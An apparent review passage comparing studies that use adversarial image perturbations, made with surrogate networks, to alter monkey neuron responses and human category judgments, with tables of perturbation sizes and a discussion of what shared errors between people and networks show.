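Researchers cannot compute gradients through a brain, so most of these studies use transfer attacks, in which an image is changed to mislead a surrogate model and then shown to an animal or a person. A better surrogate might yield a more effective change, so a failed attack does not show that the neuron or person is robust.

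The studies differ in their choice of surrogate. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ordinary networks together, after adding a first layer that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) and *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022; not the Guo who introduced SimBA) used networks fitted to recordings from monkeys. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks and no brain data.

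The studies also measure changes in different units, so the last column of the table gives them all as the typical (root mean square) change in a pixel value.

| Study | Target | Size as reported | Typical change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Monkey neurons | L2 of 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Monkey neurons and people | Mean squared change of 200 to 800 | 14 to 28 |
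| Elsayed and colleagues | People, brief viewing | L-infinity of 32, or 40 in one test | At most 32, or 40 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | People, no time limit | L-infinity of 2 to 16 | At most 2 to 16 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | People, 200 milliseconds | L2 of up to 30 | At most 20 |

### Neurons

Yuan and colleagues recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys. They altered human faces to resemble monkey faces, and monkey faces and noise patterns to resemble human faces. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish between the ordinary pictures using the neurons' responses, which it did with about 98% accuracy. They then used it to classify the responses to the altered pictures. People also sorted the altered pictures into two categories.

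The effect of untargeted changes of the same size, such as blur, or of the targeted change turned upside down, is a fairer baseline than the 50% error rate expected from guessing, because the people in the analysis had sorted more than 95% of the ordinary pictures correctly. The table shows how often pictures with the largest changes were put in the target category.

| Direction | Neurons: best attack | Neurons: best control | People: best attack | People: best control |
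|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 16% | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | Also high | 77% | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 16% | 94% | 18% |

The neuron results are clear only for noise. In the first direction, the best attack did little better than the best control. In the second, ordinary blurring and similar damage also worked so well that Yuan and colleagues did not interpret the result. People's choices showed a specific effect in all three directions.

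However, these changes were large. The largest was big enough to mix a human face half and half with the most similar monkey face in the collection. For monkey faces and noise, blending in a human face worked best, so some of these pictures may have actually contained one. Turning human faces into monkey faces was harder, and images changed using the surrogate fitted to monkey neurons misled people more often than blended images did.

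Images altered to fool 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the neurons and generally little on people. An attack needed a mean squared change of 2.1 to fool the networks on half of the human faces, and 750 to fool people. The paper describes the networks' thresholds as over 100 times lower, but that ratio compares squared changes. In L2 terms, the gap is about 19 times for human faces and 11 times for monkey faces. The gap is presumably due in part to the researchers having gradients for the networks but not for people.

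Guo and colleagues found that much smaller changes could affect single recording sites, each of which may pick up several neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex and measured each site's sensitivity as

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r(x) - r(x + \delta)\right|\right]$$

where *r* is the site's response and σ is its standard deviation across ordinary photographs. If a site's firing rate typically varies by 20 spikes per second between photographs and the attack moves it by 30, its sensitivity is 1.5.

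The researchers attacked a model of the sites, recorded the responses to the altered pictures, and refitted the model overnight. Between the second and sixth days, this made the smallest changes 2.7 times as effective. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. This second difference may be larger than measured, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while those on the monkey used an imperfect model.

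An L2 change of 4.0 was enough, on average, for a picture from a site's least preferred category to excite the site as much as one from its favourite category. For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. With a change of 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the favourite category, though the altered pictures usually did not look like that category. A site that seems to detect pressure gauges can therefore respond strongly to a slightly altered picture of a dog.

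Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox if the brain represents categories across many neurons. If it judged a category by averaging 100 neurons, an attack that moved one of them by 3 standard deviations and left the others alone would move the average by only 0.03. Moving all 100 by 0.3 in the same direction would move the average by 0.3, though no single neuron would seem especially sensitive. Robust neurons are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robust vision.

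The reply depends on the assumption that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, which the experiment did not test. The assumption is plausible for the smallest changes. When Guo and colleagues asked people whether an original picture and a copy with an L2 change of 1 were identical, people answered correctly 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

### People

In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that interrupt visual processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Adversarial changes caused more errors than the same changes turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues report a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in their first experiment, which appears to use the same data.

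The changes might have hidden useful parts of the picture without suggesting another class. This explanation became more likely when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, and people still made more errors with the adversarial changes (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). It less easily explains another test by Elsayed and colleagues, who changed a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" and made people choose between the two. If the changes had no influence, people would have picked the targeted class half of the time, but they picked it significantly more often in all three groups.

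Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes without a time limit, with nearly 400 people in each experiment. In the most convincing one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They picked the more cat-like version in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. If people just preferred the sharper version, they would pick it both times and match the attack's intention 50% of the time on average. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people picked the intended version 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. Over all sizes up to 16 steps, people averaged about 55 to 57%.

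An effect of 2 percentage points is hard to detect. The standard error falls to 1 point only after about 2,500 independent answers, so no single viewer would notice the influence on their own choices.

Gaziv and colleagues found far larger effects. Their participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal categories, so chance accuracy was about 11%. With an L2 budget of 30, attacks on an adversarially trained network stopped people from reporting the original category about 90% of the time. Targeted attacks led people to pick the attacker's target category about 60% of the time. Attacks on an ordinary network and blending in a photograph from the target category both had almost no effect at the same budget. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

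A budget of 16 steps per number is close to Gaziv and colleagues' typical maximum of 20, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. The surrogate seems to matter more. Many small changes that fool an ordinary network don't fool an adversarially trained one, so an attack on it has to alter features that people are more likely to use too. Robust surrogates also worked better against robust classifiers. Still, changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second adversarially trained network.

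It is less clear that these people were misled. Gaziv and colleagues count any answer other than the original category as an error, but if most people call the changed picture a dog, it may now be a picture of a dog. Guo and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others showing that an L2 budget above 20 is large enough to paste in a new object. The results at a budget of 30 are better evidence that recognisable pictures of different categories can be surprisingly close in L2 distance than that people make mistakes.

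Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, looked for pictures on which people disagree. They used a diffusion model to generate digits that two classifiers would label differently, for example as "3" and "7". These pictures have no original, so there is no perturbation size to report. In 116,715 trials, 246 people labelled 19,943 such pictures with a digit from 0 to 9, where guessing would match a given digit 10% of the time. For roughly 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

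A picture counted as a full success if each intended digit also received at least 10% of the answers. With about six answers per picture, one person's slip could be enough for a digit to reach that threshold. A follow-up with 18 people gives better evidence of lasting differences between individuals. The researchers adjusted a network to each person's earlier answers and generated pictures that two people should read differently. The share of pictures that split a pair between the intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points, but among those pictures, the share on which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 points.

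### What do shared errors show?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They found the effect with both convolutional networks and transformers. Because transformers resemble the visual system much less, they argue that similar anatomy cannot be the main cause. In a direct comparison, people preferred the transformer's pictures as examples of the target class. The transformer's perturbations followed edges more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges.

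Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had drawn a similar conclusion from people's ability to guess how a network would label strange images. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 "fooling images", which are evolved patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. About 90% of the participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

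Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure is a share of participants, not of answers. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one of the 48 images on average. The analysis counted everyone with at least two matches, and half of those with exactly one. By chance, 26% of guessers would have two or more matches and 37% would have one, so random guessing would have produced a figure of 45%. In the real experiment, participants agreed with the network on about 10% of images on average, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in its two versions agreed with the network on half of the images.

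Dujmović and colleagues also tested how much people's agreement with a network depends on the wrong labels offered. A network labelled one image, an orange curve, "volcano". People can easily rule out "keyboard" for such an image, but not "table lamp" or "lighter". For ten images with four labels each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% when those labels shared an obvious feature with the image, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing different fooling images for the same ten labels could push agreement below chance.

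Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices, and people picked the first 62% of the time. But the network usually gave its first choice more than 99% confidence, so the second may not have been a tempting alternative for a person.

The criticism is strong for fooling images but applies less directly to small changes to photographs. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment with two questions, the original picture gives no clue to which version is more cat-like, so people must be responding to something in the perturbation. It could still be something fairly simple, such as a few added edges that look like fur. People and networks would then share a feature, but this wouldn't be evidence that they recognise cats in the same way.

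Other results also suggest that the overlap is limited. The strength of a picture's effect on people correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with the strength of its effect on an unseen network. Yuan and colleagues found that altered faces that misled monkey neurons tended to mislead people too, about as consistently as variation between individuals allowed. The networks' errors generally matched the monkey or human responses less well.

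### Searching on people directly

All the small-perturbation studies start with an image that misleads a network, so they cannot find changes that mislead people but not networks. They also cannot explain why people with unlimited time do so well. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that these people may be more robust, or may have weaknesses that attacks on these networks do not find. A search guided by people's responses could look for those weaknesses.

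The main obstacle to finding such changes with human raters is the number of answers needed. Suppose the best small change to a 224 by 224 image would shift people's choices by 40 percentage points. A random change of the same size typically has a cosine of 0.0026 with the best one, so it would shift choices by about 0.1 points if the effect were proportional to the cosine. Detecting that shift with a margin of two standard errors would take roughly a million answers. At one answer every two seconds, testing that one change would take more than three weeks without a break.

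A practical search would have to vary far fewer numbers or start from a surrogate model's suggestions. The search for distracting ladybirds varied fewer numbers, but did not limit the size of the changes. Guo and colleagues propose repeating their neuron experiment with people, which would mean refitting the surrogate to people's answers after each round. Wei and colleagues' follow-up completed one such round, but with generated digits.

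Even an efficient search would need a separate test of whether its pictures had changed class, because a program that rewards the answer "dog" will draw a dog whenever the budget allows. Researchers could ask other people to judge the pictures without a time limit, but that test could not identify images that mislead people however long they look. They would also need new viewers, since anyone who has seen the original already knows the answer, and the search would then have to handle differences between people as well as noise.
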